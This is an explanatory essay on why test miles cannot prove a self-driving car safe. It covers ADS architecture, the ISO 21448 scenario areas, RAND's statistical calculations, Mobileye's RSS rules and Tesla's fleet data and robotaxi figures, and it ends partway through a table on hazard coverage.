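# Why miles driven cannot prove a self-driving car safe, and how its architecture can adapt to the unforeseen

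## How a driverless car is built and what it cannot foresee

A self-driving car uses hardware and software, together called an automated driving system (ADS), to drive itself. The system senses the surroundings, works out where the car should go, and steers, brakes and accelerates. Developers program and train such systems, test them in simulation and on public roads, and then let them carry passengers. Sooner or later, a car encounters something its developers did not foresee. The outcome then depends a good deal on the system's architecture, meaning its components and how they are connected.

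### From a ball in the road to the brakes

A car is driving itself at 40 km/h along a residential street with cars parked on both sides. A ball rolls out from between two parked cars, twenty metres ahead.

*A Standard Driven Software Architecture for Fully Autonomous Vehicles* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) proposes a functional architecture, which specifies what each part of the system must do and leaves the choice of algorithms to the manufacturer. Cameras record an image of the ball, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) measure its range, and interface software converts these raw measurements into a form the rest of the system can use. Other sensors measure the car's own speed and motion.

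Sensor fusion combines these streams because each sensor is noisy in its own way. The camera may supply a round red patch and the radar a speed, which fusion merges into one object with a position, a speed and a class. The world model then combines that object with stored maps, the car's own state and what the system recorded a moment ago to form a complete picture of the street.

The next component, behaviour generation, predicts how the scene will develop, drafts several courses of action (drive on, slow down, stop, move left) and picks one with an objective function, a formula that scores each option. If the car is to allow for a child running after the ball, this component or the world model has to do so, because no sensor has detected a child.

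Planning turns the chosen behaviour into an obstacle-free trajectory and calls on ready-made functions, such as lane keeping, to carry it out. Vehicle control converts the trajectory into a steering angle and a target speed, and selects whether to reach that speed with less throttle, engine braking or the brakes. Actuator interfaces pass the commands to the hardware.

All this takes time, and in fast traffic a plan can be out of date before the car executes it. Serban and colleagues therefore also provide a shorter path. A component that keeps the car's distance from whatever is ahead needs hardly any world model. It uses only the current gap, a reference gap and the car's speed, and it brakes when the gap shrinks too far. The brakes may then receive two commands at once, a gentle one from the planner and a hard one from an emergency function, so each message has to carry a priority flag.

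System and safety management runs in parallel with the whole chain, and Serban and colleagues deliberately keep it separate. It includes the emergency functions and an internal monitor, which they liken to a watchdog, that detects malfunctions and triggers a safe response. This monitor will catch a camera that has stopped sending images, but it will miss the error when the camera works and the software downstream draws the wrong conclusion from a ball. More ambitious runtime monitors are meant to fill that gap by watching the driving system and signalling when something looks wrong or unfamiliar.

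End-to-end systems replace most of this chain with one learned model that maps sensor data to a driving plan. This avoids passing errors from module to module but makes it much harder for engineers to find out why the car acted as it did. Modular designs were still the most common on the road at the start of 2026, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026), but hybrids that keep some modules and train them jointly were appearing at companies such as Tesla and Wayve.

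### Levels, limits and the fallback

A car needs less of the chain when a person does more of the driving. The engineering standards body SAE International defines the usual scale, from Level 0 to Level 5, in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 0 the person does everything. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 system handles both, but the person must still watch the road and react. From Level 3 up, the system also watches the road, and only these levels count as ADS. A Level 3 system may need a person to take over, so someone must stay ready. A Level 4 system handles its own failures but drives only within set limits, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. Robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel are Level 4.

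Those limits are called the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and areas for which the developers designed the system. Serban and colleagues contrast a vehicle for sunny weather in one part of a city with a vehicle for mountain roads in winter. The two have different requirements, and a test of one is poor evidence about the other. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) uses the same concept in its standard ISO 21448 and counts the state of the vehicle, such as its available computing power, among the conditions.

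Fallback is the response when the system fails, detects that it cannot drive adequately or leaves its domain. The driver or the system either keeps driving or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable state, usually a stop, for when the car cannot safely complete its trip. One of ISO's examples is a sensor blocked by ice. A Level 4 car would have to detect the blocked sensor and pull over by itself.

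Every step of that depends on detection. A car that has misjudged the ball has detected nothing amiss, and so no fallback begins.

### Broken, or working as designed

Suppose the car drives on, and a child runs out after the ball. Investigators might later find a broken cable between camera and computer, or a programming error that froze the world model. Such faults fall under an older standard, ISO 26262, which covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Under it, developers analyse what could go wrong at the level of the whole vehicle, set safety goals, and build in measures against random hardware failures and systematic errors. The standard is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe and that danger comes from departing from it.

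The investigators might also find that every component met its specification. The image was sharp, the fusion software classified the ball correctly, and the behaviour software gave "drive on" the best score because a ball is soft and the lane was otherwise clear. But nobody had programmed or trained the system to account for the fact that a child often follows a ball.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, as when an uncommon road sign is left out and the system cannot process it, or a limit of the technology, such as a sensor's short range. Either may have no effect for years until some circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle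 ahead and brakes.

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, worked through a hypothetical street much like the one with the ball. An automated car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is ordinary lane following at a speed that leaves no room to brake. They trace it to a missing specification, because nobody had defined "occluded areas" as places that can contain people. The remedy is to represent such areas in the world model, to require the car to respond to pedestrians it cannot yet detect, and, if the software learns from data, to label occluded areas in the training set. These changes are readily achievable once someone has noticed the gap.

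The boundary between the two standards is not entirely sharp. ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, meaning a design error, but treats it separately because the countermeasures differ. An engineer can find a broken cable by comparing the car with its specification, but if the specification itself is incomplete, the comparison will not reveal the problem.

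### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 organises the search for such holes by sorting driving scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether the car handles them safely. The 2022 edition keeps this scheme from its predecessor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), which sets a goal for three of the four resulting areas.

- Known safe (Area 1). A ball rolls out in daylight, the developers have tested this many times, and the car brakes. The goal is to enlarge this area, or at least not to lose any of it.
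- Known unsafe (Area 2). Some towns paint an optical illusion of a child on the road to slow drivers down, and a vision system may brake hard for a child who is not there. Developers who know this can check the image against radar, or analyse how the picture shifts as the car moves, since a flat drawing shifts differently from a solid body. The scenario then moves to Area 1. Where no technical remedy works, they can restrict the use of the function instead.
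- Unknown unsafe (Area 3). An algorithm detects a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then discards the detection because no pedestrian moves that fast. ISO gives this case in a discussion of countermeasures, and for any team that has not thought of skateboards it belongs here. An example that one can write down has, for its author, already left the area.
- Unknown safe (Area 4). Someone crosses the street inside a carnival dragon. No one tested for dragons, but the car stops for anything of that size. ISO names this area for completeness and makes no further use of it.

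ISO's 2019 text asks developers to shrink the unknown unsafe area as far as they can "with an acceptable level of effort", and to move every hazardous scenario they detect into Area 2. The wording is loose, but it is hard to see how it could be tighter, because nobody can count unknown scenarios. Developers must instead argue that the area is small enough, drawing on systematic analysis, design measures and dedicated experiments. One useful design measure, which ISO gives for the skateboarder case, is a separate braking system whose sensing and processing are independent of the algorithm that made the mistake. Such a safeguard can also help with errors that no one has listed.

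The 2022 edition also requires developers to show that the risk remaining from unknown hazardous scenarios meets an acceptance criterion fixed beforehand, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). The recommended methods include exploring real traffic for new scenarios and testing a fleet over long periods. After release, developers must keep monitoring the cars, partly to check whether the risk estimate made at release was right.

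An acceptance criterion needs a benchmark, typically the record of human drivers. The standard's worked example concerns emergency brakes that activate for no reason. It divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions in that year to get the average distance between collisions. The brakes must not misfire more often than human drivers cause such crashes, and developers can calculate how far they need to drive to demonstrate this. Betschinske and colleagues note that, for a system that does all the driving, the same derivation gives a distance that no one could feasibly drive.

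In this scheme, engineers use test miles to find scenarios nobody had listed and to estimate an upper limit on how often the scenarios still unlisted are likely to cause harm. A single strange encounter can be a valuable discovery but contribute almost nothing to that estimate.

### Why the open road has no complete specification

Nolte and colleagues hold that developers cannot empty Area 3, even in principle. Better analysis reduces the uncertainty of an open world but never eliminates it, because developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet over its lifetime. Some of what it will meet does not exist yet when they write the specification. Other people on the road are also unpredictable, and they respond to the car. These limits apply however the system works inside. With learned software, the training data take over part of the specification's role, and the problem becomes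 whether those data represent the road.

Narrowing the operational design domain helps less than one might expect, because even a company that excludes snow, motorways and night driving can hardly exclude balls, children or roadworks from a city street.

Listing the objects that may appear is also not enough, because the same objects can call for different driving. Ullrich and colleagues compare two scenes in which the sensors report a similar stretch of free road. In one, traffic is jammed in the right-hand lane of a highway, and the car may use the free lane beside it. In the other, a school bus waits on the left, a school stands on the right, and lessons have just ended. The legal speed may be too fast there, depending on whether it is a school day or a holiday.

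Scenarios of this sort form what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Ullrich and colleagues call the tail open because new kinds of event keep appearing. Their examples from American roads include automated cars that got stuck in wet concrete and others that failed to clear the way for emergency vehicles. Engineers usually respond by adding a function for each gap they discover. Software that recognises sirens and locates their source may solve the ambulance problem, but it does nothing about the concrete, and each addition makes the system more complex and fixes more of its structure by hand. Ullrich and colleagues think this works against the flexibility needed to handle the long tail. They place some hope in learned systems that generalise beyond their training, but they also report that early end-to-end designs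 were more sensitive than modular ones to conditions that differ from the training data.

Anyone who puts a driverless car on an open road must therefore answer two questions. The first is what the miles already driven can prove, given that the worst unknowns may not have turned up in them. The second is how the system can change when it meets an unknown, within seconds in one car or over weeks across a fleet. Changing the system makes the first question harder to answer. Miles are evidence about the system that drove them, and a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, relies on that evidence. Once the developers change the software to handle wet concrete, they have a somewhat different system, which has not driven those miles.

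## RAND's calculation of 2016: how many miles would prove a car safe

In 2013, 32,719 people died in motor vehicle crashes in the United States. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the fatality rate for human drivers was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. Anyone trying to show by driving that an automated car kills fewer people has to wait for a very rare event.

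*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American policy research institute, calculates how long it would take to prove a self-driving car safe by test driving. It starts from Google's test fleet, whose 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in automated mode with 11 crashes and no deaths. Human drivers would cause 0.014 deaths over that distance on average. Cars ten times as deadly would most likely have killed nobody either, so the absence of deaths was almost no evidence of how deadly Google's cars were. The number of miles needed depends on what the testers want to show.

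### Driving without a death

The least demanding test is to drive a long way and kill no one. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, and R = 1 − F the chance of completing that mile without one. A fleet then has a chance of Rⁿ of completing n miles without a death. Suppose the fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers. If n is so large that Rⁿ has fallen to 5%, such a fleet would rarely get that far with a clean record. Testers whose fleet does get that far can claim with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human one. With C for the confidence level:

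C = 1 − Rⁿ, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, R is 0.9999999891, and 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without a death. That is about three times the average distance between deaths, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Kalra and Paddock converted the miles into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. This fleet, larger than any they knew of, would cover about 22 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to drive the required distance. A bigger fleet would take less time but would have to cover the same distance.

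The 275 million miles are a minimum, because a single death along the way raises the distance to about 435 million miles. Even 275 million miles without a death would support only the claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Testers could settle for less confidence, such as the 50% the car industry sometimes uses for vehicle components. That would cut the distance to 64 million miles, but it is a weak standard for a claim about deaths.

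### Measuring the rate

Any large fleet will eventually kill someone, so testers also need a method for records that include deaths. If they count x deaths in n miles, their estimate of the rate is x/n. By chance alone the count would differ from one run of the test to the next, typically by about √x, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96√x on either side. As a fraction of the count, that margin is 1.96/√x. For a margin of 20% the testers need

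x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

A fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, which would take the 100 cars 400 years. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths, so cutting it from 20% to 10% takes four times as many deaths and miles, and cutting it to 5% takes sixteen times as many, or about 140 billion miles.

### Showing that the car is better

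Most people want to know whether automated cars are safer than human drivers. The distance then depends on how much safer they are. Kalra and Paddock write H for the human rate and suppose that the car's true rate, λ, is 20% lower, at 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The testers may claim an improvement only if the upper end of their confidence interval lies below H. They can expect this after

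n = λ × (1.645 / (H − λ))²

where 1.645 is the value for a one-sided test at 95% confidence. The result is just under 5 billion miles, or 225 years.

Later papers often quote this number, but a reliable test would need more miles. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and automated cars that are 20% safer should cause about 43. The testers can claim an improvement only if they count 43 deaths or fewer, so such cars would fail the test by chance about half the time.

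A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. To raise the power from 50% to 80%, Kalra and Paddock replace 1.645 in the formula with 1.645 + 0.842. This raises the required distance to 11.3 billion miles, or 518 years. Their study contains both results, but its summary table uses the larger one, so 11 billion is the better figure to cite.

The test takes more miles when the improvement over human drivers is smaller. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles, a number Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous". The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* points out that a car ten times better than a human would need far fewer, though the first cars on the market will not be that good. Even a car ten times better would need about 275 million miles, because a shorter distance without a death would still be compatible with the human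 rate. It would have roughly a 74% chance of driving that far without a death.

German engineers reached a similar order of magnitude. In *How to Address the Approval Trap for Autonomous Vehicles*, Winner (2015) divides the test distance by the expected distance between two events, then uses the Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of rare, independent events) to find the probability of each number of events. If the two distances are equal, the car still has a 37% chance of recording no events. Winner and a colleague, Wachenfeld, estimated that a fleet would have to drive 6.62 billion kilometres, or about 4.1 billion miles.

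### Why injuries take fewer miles and safer cars take more

Kalra and Paddock repeated the calculations for reported injuries and reported crashes. All the distances below are for 95% confidence.

| What the test should show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, after a test without failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
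| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Rate 20% below the human one, at 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of events observed, so testers can estimate an injury rate from 96 injuries as precisely as a death rate from 96 deaths. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death, so testers need about one seventieth of the miles to estimate the injury rate.

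By the same arithmetic, a safer car's death rate takes more miles to measure. If a car were ten times safer than a human driver, its fleet would have to drive 88 billion miles to produce the 96 deaths needed to estimate its rate to within 20%. Testers could learn quite quickly that it was safer than human drivers, but they would still have only a vague idea of how safe it was. A developer would find it even harder to tell whether this month's software is safer than last month's, because both rates are low and the difference between them is probably small.

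Counting crashes instead of deaths would reduce the miles needed. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, argued that seat belts and airbags will still prevent crashes from becoming fatal when the driver is a computer. On that view, 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each in a year, a million miles in all, would be enough to show with 95% confidence that their crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

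That would make testing feasible, but it assumes that an automated car has the same ratio of minor to fatal crashes as a human driver. A car that never gets distracted could avoid most bumps in slow traffic and still, very rarely, drive at full speed into something it failed to recognise. Its crash rate would then be low, but its death rate might not be. Unreported crashes also distort the comparison. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles but an estimated 382 in total, so if a company records every scrape, its cars will look less safe than they are when testers compare them with the lower number.

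Still, a fleet that crashed half as often as the reported human rate would have about a three-in-four chance of demonstrating an improvement within 10 million miles. Automotive Fleet's *New testing methods urged for self driving cars* quotes Paddock as saying that even that distance would not allow statistical conclusions about safety, which is plainly right for deaths but seems too strong for crashes.

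### What the sums take for granted

The formulas treat each mile as an independent draw with the same small chance of failure. But a crash is more likely at a busy junction at night than on an empty road at noon, so the failure rate is constant only as an average over a fixed mixture of driving. The miles are not independent either, because cars that run the same software have the same faults, and one power cut or flood can affect many of them in the same hour. A fleet can therefore drive a very long way before an event reveals a fault, and then have several failures at once.

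Unchanged software is another condition. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the journal version of *Driving to safety*, point out that developers will improve the cars whenever tests reveal a weakness. They expect the changes to be for the better but warn that these may mean still more miles. (They also disclose that Kalra's spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, and state that neither the spouse nor Google influenced the work.)

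The test roads also have to represent the roads the car will later drive on. Kalra and Paddock had in mind a car that can drive anywhere, so they compared it with all American traffic, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate. Excluding motorcycles lowers the human fatality rate, which makes the required distance longer. A taxi service that operates in only part of one city needs to be compared with human drivers on the same streets.

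Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as a known number, but a single year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate. Testers who allow for uncertainty in the human rate as well as the car's need more miles. The human rate also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate a test without a death would have had to cover 173 million miles.

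The safety engineer Phil Koopman regards the study as dated. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he lists reasons why such a calculation cannot establish that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Software updates, perhaps weekly, may invalidate earlier experience, as may changes in the surroundings. Companies have an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark, for example by comparing their low-risk driving with averages that include high-risk conditions. He also thinks net failure rates leave out much of what matters, such as whether a car shifts risk from one group of people to another. Most of these objections make a favourable result from miles driven less convincing, so they strengthen Kalra and Paddock's pessimism about proving safety by driving.

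If regulators agreed to admit cars that are at most slightly worse than human drivers, and the cars were in fact better, a "non-inferiority" test would need fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock mention this option but don't work it out.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide the evidence that a self-driving car is safe, and that developers should add simulation, tests of particular scenarios and pilot projects. Some readers wrongly took this to mean that nobody could ever test a self-driving car. Even with these additions, Kalra and Paddock expected uncertainty to remain when the cars went on sale, and they asked for regulations that change as evidence comes in.

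### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers who certify aircraft had met this obstacle long before. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average, and with 10,000 copies the first failure would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Car companies have an advantage here, since a robotaxi can earn fares while it collects test data.

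Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate the trend. Using data from six programs, they found that just discovering the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The other shortcut is redundancy. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer acts on the majority's answer. If three versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail independently, a given pair fails together only about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can measure the first rate and multiply to get the second. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so the failures may not be independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence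 would allow. Testing also can't confirm independence at such low failure rates. If two versions really fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than the multiplication predicts, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure.

In the same year Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the matter in terms of what an observer may reasonably believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing should put the probability of a further time t without failure at

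t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand, and an observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first watch a billion. Likewise, 275 million miles without a death give even odds that the next 275 million will also be free of deaths. An observer can justify more optimism only with strong prior beliefs, which need evidence of their own.

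Littlewood and Strigini also explain why the last improvements take the longest. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and programmers remove them. The remaining faults each appear very seldom. In data from some large systems, about a third of all faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. The long tail of road events probably has much the same effect on a driving system. Programmers also cannot assume that a repair works, because it may introduce a new fault, and the harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. The only way Littlewood and Strigini see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

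In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) still thought the argument held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the simulation and the software that judges its results could be trusted. They also rejected the idea that one numerical limit applies to every system. They suggested that for some systems, society might set a lower requirement at first and openly treat it as a political decision about acceptable risk.

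### Driving rules in place of miles

Mobileye, which supplies cameras and software for cars, drew a more radical conclusion. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) reject miles driven as proof of safety and propose to prove mathematically that the car's decisions are safe.

Their case against miles assumes that human drivers have a fatality risk of one in a million per hour, and that society will demand a risk a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that lower risk takes at least a billion hours of driving, or about 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. These inputs are rougher than RAND's. One death per million hours at that speed is one per 30 million miles, three times the actual American rate, and the factor of a thousand is a guess about public opinion. Their two other objections do not depend on the exact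 number. If one line of the planning software changes, the testing has to start again, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. And a company can accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads that hardly test the car's decisions.

They do not expect simulation to solve the problem. Suppose engineers show that a simulator correctly predicts one driving program's crash rate, then write a new program that, very rarely, does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model how people react to that behavior, so its accuracy with the old program does not guarantee accuracy with the new one.

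Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It rests on five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is something other drivers give, and a car must not simply take it.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

The rule about hitting someone from behind shows how the method works. One car follows another in the same lane, and the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The follower needs a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too. The gap is safe if the cars do not touch even so, which gives a minimum distance of

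d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the strongest acceleration during that time, b is the braking that the rear car will at least achieve, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

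The safe gap is about 40 metres if both cars travel at 72 km/h, the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a half-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². When the gap becomes smaller, the rear car must, after its response time, brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car ahead. The car starts in a safe situation, and the proof shows, step by step through time, that the prescribed response takes it from every safe situation to another without a collision. They extend the approach to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views.

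Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues guarantee that the car will not cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everyone on the road followed the rules. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbour swerves into it, and they state that no rule can prevent this. The guarantee is weaker than a promise of a low death rate, and nobody can derive a death rate from it without knowing how often other people break the rules.

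The proof also depends on the numbers in the formula. If the front car brakes harder than B, the rear car may hit it. Setting B very high covers more cases but makes the car leave such large gaps that it blocks traffic. At the extreme, it has to treat every car ahead as stationary, which in the example means a gap of 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values. The car must also account for its own braking limits. If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, the safe gap in the example is nearly 59 metres, and a car that keeps 40 metres is in danger even though its own calculation shows no violation.

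Most importantly, the rules assume that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. The formula takes the position and speed of the car in front from the world model. If the sensors have missed a lorry, or the fusion software has discarded it, the car has no gap to calculate and can crash while obeying every rule. The rule on limited visibility gives developers a requirement they might otherwise forget, for cases such as a child running out after a ball, but the car still has to notice that parked vehicles are blocking its view. Littlewood and Strigini had made the general point in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may differ from the real ones.

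Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognize this and treat sensing separately. What a camera records depends very little on how the car drives, so engineers can test perception, but not planning, on recordings. They also want at least two independent subsystems to detect every object. If each subsystem misses something dangerous once in about 30,000 hours, both miss it only about once in a billion hours, so the researchers estimate that around 100,000 hours of recorded driving would suffice for testing.

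Butler and Finelli warned about this multiplication. It is more plausible here than for programs written to a common specification, because a camera and a radar work on different physical principles. But heavy spray can impair both, and so can a strange object that neither subsystem's developers thought to include in their data. 100,000 hours of recordings will contain few of the very rare events that would show whether the two fail independently in such cases. With RSS, developers could rewrite the planning software without driving 30 billion miles again, as long as they can show that the new version keeps the rules. If they change the perception software, they need fresh evidence that it still recognises what is on the road.

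## Tesla's case for more data: whether enough driving covers the rare events

Driving more miles can make a self-driving car safer, even if it cannot prove the car safe, because developers can train the software on whatever the cars meet. Tesla, the American electric car maker, has built its approach on this. Its customers can pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. FSD is a Level 2 system, which according to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) "does not make the vehicle autonomous". But every car that runs it carries cameras through ordinary traffic, and Tesla can learn from what they record.

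In January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on X that roughly "10 billion miles of training data is needed to achieve safe unsupervised self ..." because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". He had earlier suggested that 6 billion miles would be enough, according to Electrek. Teslarati's *Tesla's Elon Musk* identifies the January post as a reply to Paul Beisel, formerly of Apple and Rivian, who had written about the gap between demonstrations and products. The chip maker Nvidia had just announced its own self-driving plans, CleanTechnica recounts in *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Tesla's supporters were arguing that Nvidia was far behind in real-world training, so Musk's figure also served as a claim about a competitor.

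Musk's figure is for the data needed to build a self-driving car. It is close only by coincidence to the 11 billion miles that RAND calculated it would take to show that a finished car is a 20% improvement on human drivers.

### How a fleet collects rare cases

A hundred test cars may never encounter a loose horse on a motorway, but a few million customers' cars probably will. Tesla has over three million cars in the United States, and their owners manually drive them more than 30 billion miles a year. The cars cannot upload all the video they record, so they have to select which parts to send.

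Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described the method in a conference talk in 2021. Engineers had written 221 triggers, small programs that save a clip when something looks suspicious, for example when the camera and the radar disagree. Tesla labels the clips, retrains the network on them and installs the new version in customers' cars, where it runs without controlling anything. Tesla then collects clips of the new version's mistakes and repeats the process.

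Supervised driving adds a useful signal, because when a driver takes over, the software may have been about to make a mistake. The best feature of Tesla's strategy is that these takeovers can reveal hazards nobody foresaw, whereas a data-collection trigger written for a known problem will mostly find more examples of that problem.

Tesla does not need to collect every possible case if the network generalises. A network that has learned to slow down for deer, dogs and cattle ought to slow down for a llama.

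### Supervised miles and driverless miles

FSD had covered nearly 6 billion miles by the end of September 2025. It passed 10 billion a few months after Musk's post, when the fleet was adding about 29 million miles a day, according to Carscoops. The counter on Tesla's website stood at 18.0 billion in late November 2026, including 7.17 billion in cities, and the latest billion had taken little more than three weeks, the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala reported in *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. The total covers several years and many software versions, and the counter does not show how many miles were driven on the current one.

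Tesla reached ten billion miles without releasing an unsupervised version to customers. It now expects to do so in the second quarter of 2027, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab gets a for sale date at last* (2026). In October 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on self-driving, acknowledged that the main obstacles to expanding its taxi service were still technological, as ABC Color reported in *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). Yet Tesla did not wait for ten billion miles before running taxis with no employee aboard. It has counted those taxi miles since 22 January 2026, the month of Musk's post. Ten billion is best read as a rough guess at the miles needed for driving almost anywhere, and a taxi service in part of one city can start with fewer.

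Tesla's driverless total is small but growing fast. It was 380,000 miles in July, according to Compton in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (2026), and 3.1 million by 18 October, two thirds of them in Austin and the rest in five other cities in Texas and Florida. By 24 November it had passed 6 million. On 2 December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether these included supervised ones. The total had grown by about three million in the five weeks before 24 November, so a rise of four million in the next eight days suggests that the two figures count different things. Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area still has a safety driver in every car, so its miles aren't part of the driverless total, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi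 Tesla* (2026).

At the end of November there were about 3,000 supervised miles for each driverless one. A crash rate from supervised miles describes the software and the driver together, so it can't show how often the software would have crashed if nobody had been there to take over. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives Tesla's figures for North America, where cars using FSD drove 9.48 billion miles in twelve months and had 1,579 major collisions, meaning that an airbag or another restraint deployed. That is one every 6.0 million miles, compared with one every 2.0 million for Teslas that people drove by hand with the safety features on. Tesla also compares FSD with the average American car, but Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* points out that this car is more than 12 years old and often lacks modern safety features. The comparison within Tesla's own fleet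 is fairer, though people may switch FSD on for their easier trips.

Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that Tesla counted no injuries over its first 3.1 million driverless miles in collisions where the taxi made the first contact. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about one chance in 9,000 of causing none. At the national injury rate that RAND used, the expected number would be about 2.4 and the chance about 9%, although city streets have more injuries per mile than the average road. Tesla expected human drivers to have only 0.52 collisions with pedestrians and cyclists over that distance, which gives an average human driver a 59% chance of having none.

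These were also fairly easy miles. Only 113,000 of them were in rain, and AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) describes a service that keeps to slow streets. Tesla plans to add faster roads and worse weather, and each will bring hazards the record does not yet cover.

### A thousand hazards or a million

Whether more driving will uncover the remaining hazards depends on how many there are and how rare each one is. Suppose there are 1,000 types of hazard and a car meets each one once per 100 million miles on average. The car then meets a hazard of some type about once per 100,000 miles. If there were instead a million types and the car met each one only once per 100 billion miles, it would still meet a hazard about once per 100,000 miles, and a test driver would at first notice no difference between the two cases.

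If a type occurs at rate r per mile, the chance that a fleet has met it at least once after n miles is

1 − e^(−rn)

In the first world, a billion miles gives rn = 10, so the fleet has almost certainly met every type. In the second, rn = 0.01, and the fleet has met about 1% of the types. The table also assumes that engineers perfectly fix every hazard the fleet meets.

| | 1,000 types, each once per 100 million miles | 1 million types, each once per 100 billion miles |
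|---|---|---|
| Types met after 1 billion miles | practically all | 1% |
| Types met after 18 billion miles | all | 16% |
| Unfixed hazards remaining after 1 billion miles | one per 2.2 billion miles | one per 101,000 miles |
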